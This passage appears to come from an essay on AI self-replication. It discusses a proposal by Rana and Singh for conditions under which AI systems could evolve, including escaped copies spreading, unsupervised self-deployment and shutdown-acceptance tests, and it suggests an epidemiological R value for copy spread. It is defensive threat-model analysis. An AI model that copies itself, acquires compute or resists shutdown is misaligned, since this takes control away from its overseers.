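- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or combining these parts;
- whether rewards, popularity, market success or avoiding removal make some variants more common;
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions.

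The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth determines how far the process could spread. Rana and Singh would require developers to record the descent of each part of a system that later versions can inherit. They would also forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require tests of whether a system accepts shutdown under unfamiliar conditions.

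Their thresholds are mostly prohibitions, without a scale to show how close a system is to the limit. R, a measure epidemiologists use for infections, could provide one. Here it would be the average number of new copies that each copy starts before somebody stops it. If a copy makes 20 attempts to copy itself and 3 percent succeed, R is 0.6. An escaped copy then leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, copies, including itself, and the line dies out. If 6 percent succeed, R is 1.2, and the line can keep growing until defenders respond or computers run short.

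R depends on the security of the computers a system can reach, so a test in a closed environment may give the wrong value. R also measures only whether copies will multiply. Predicting what they will become requires the other information Rana and Singh ask for: what the copies inherit and which differences help them spread. Developers can record this for systems they run themselves, but not for copies of published weights that other people modify in private.
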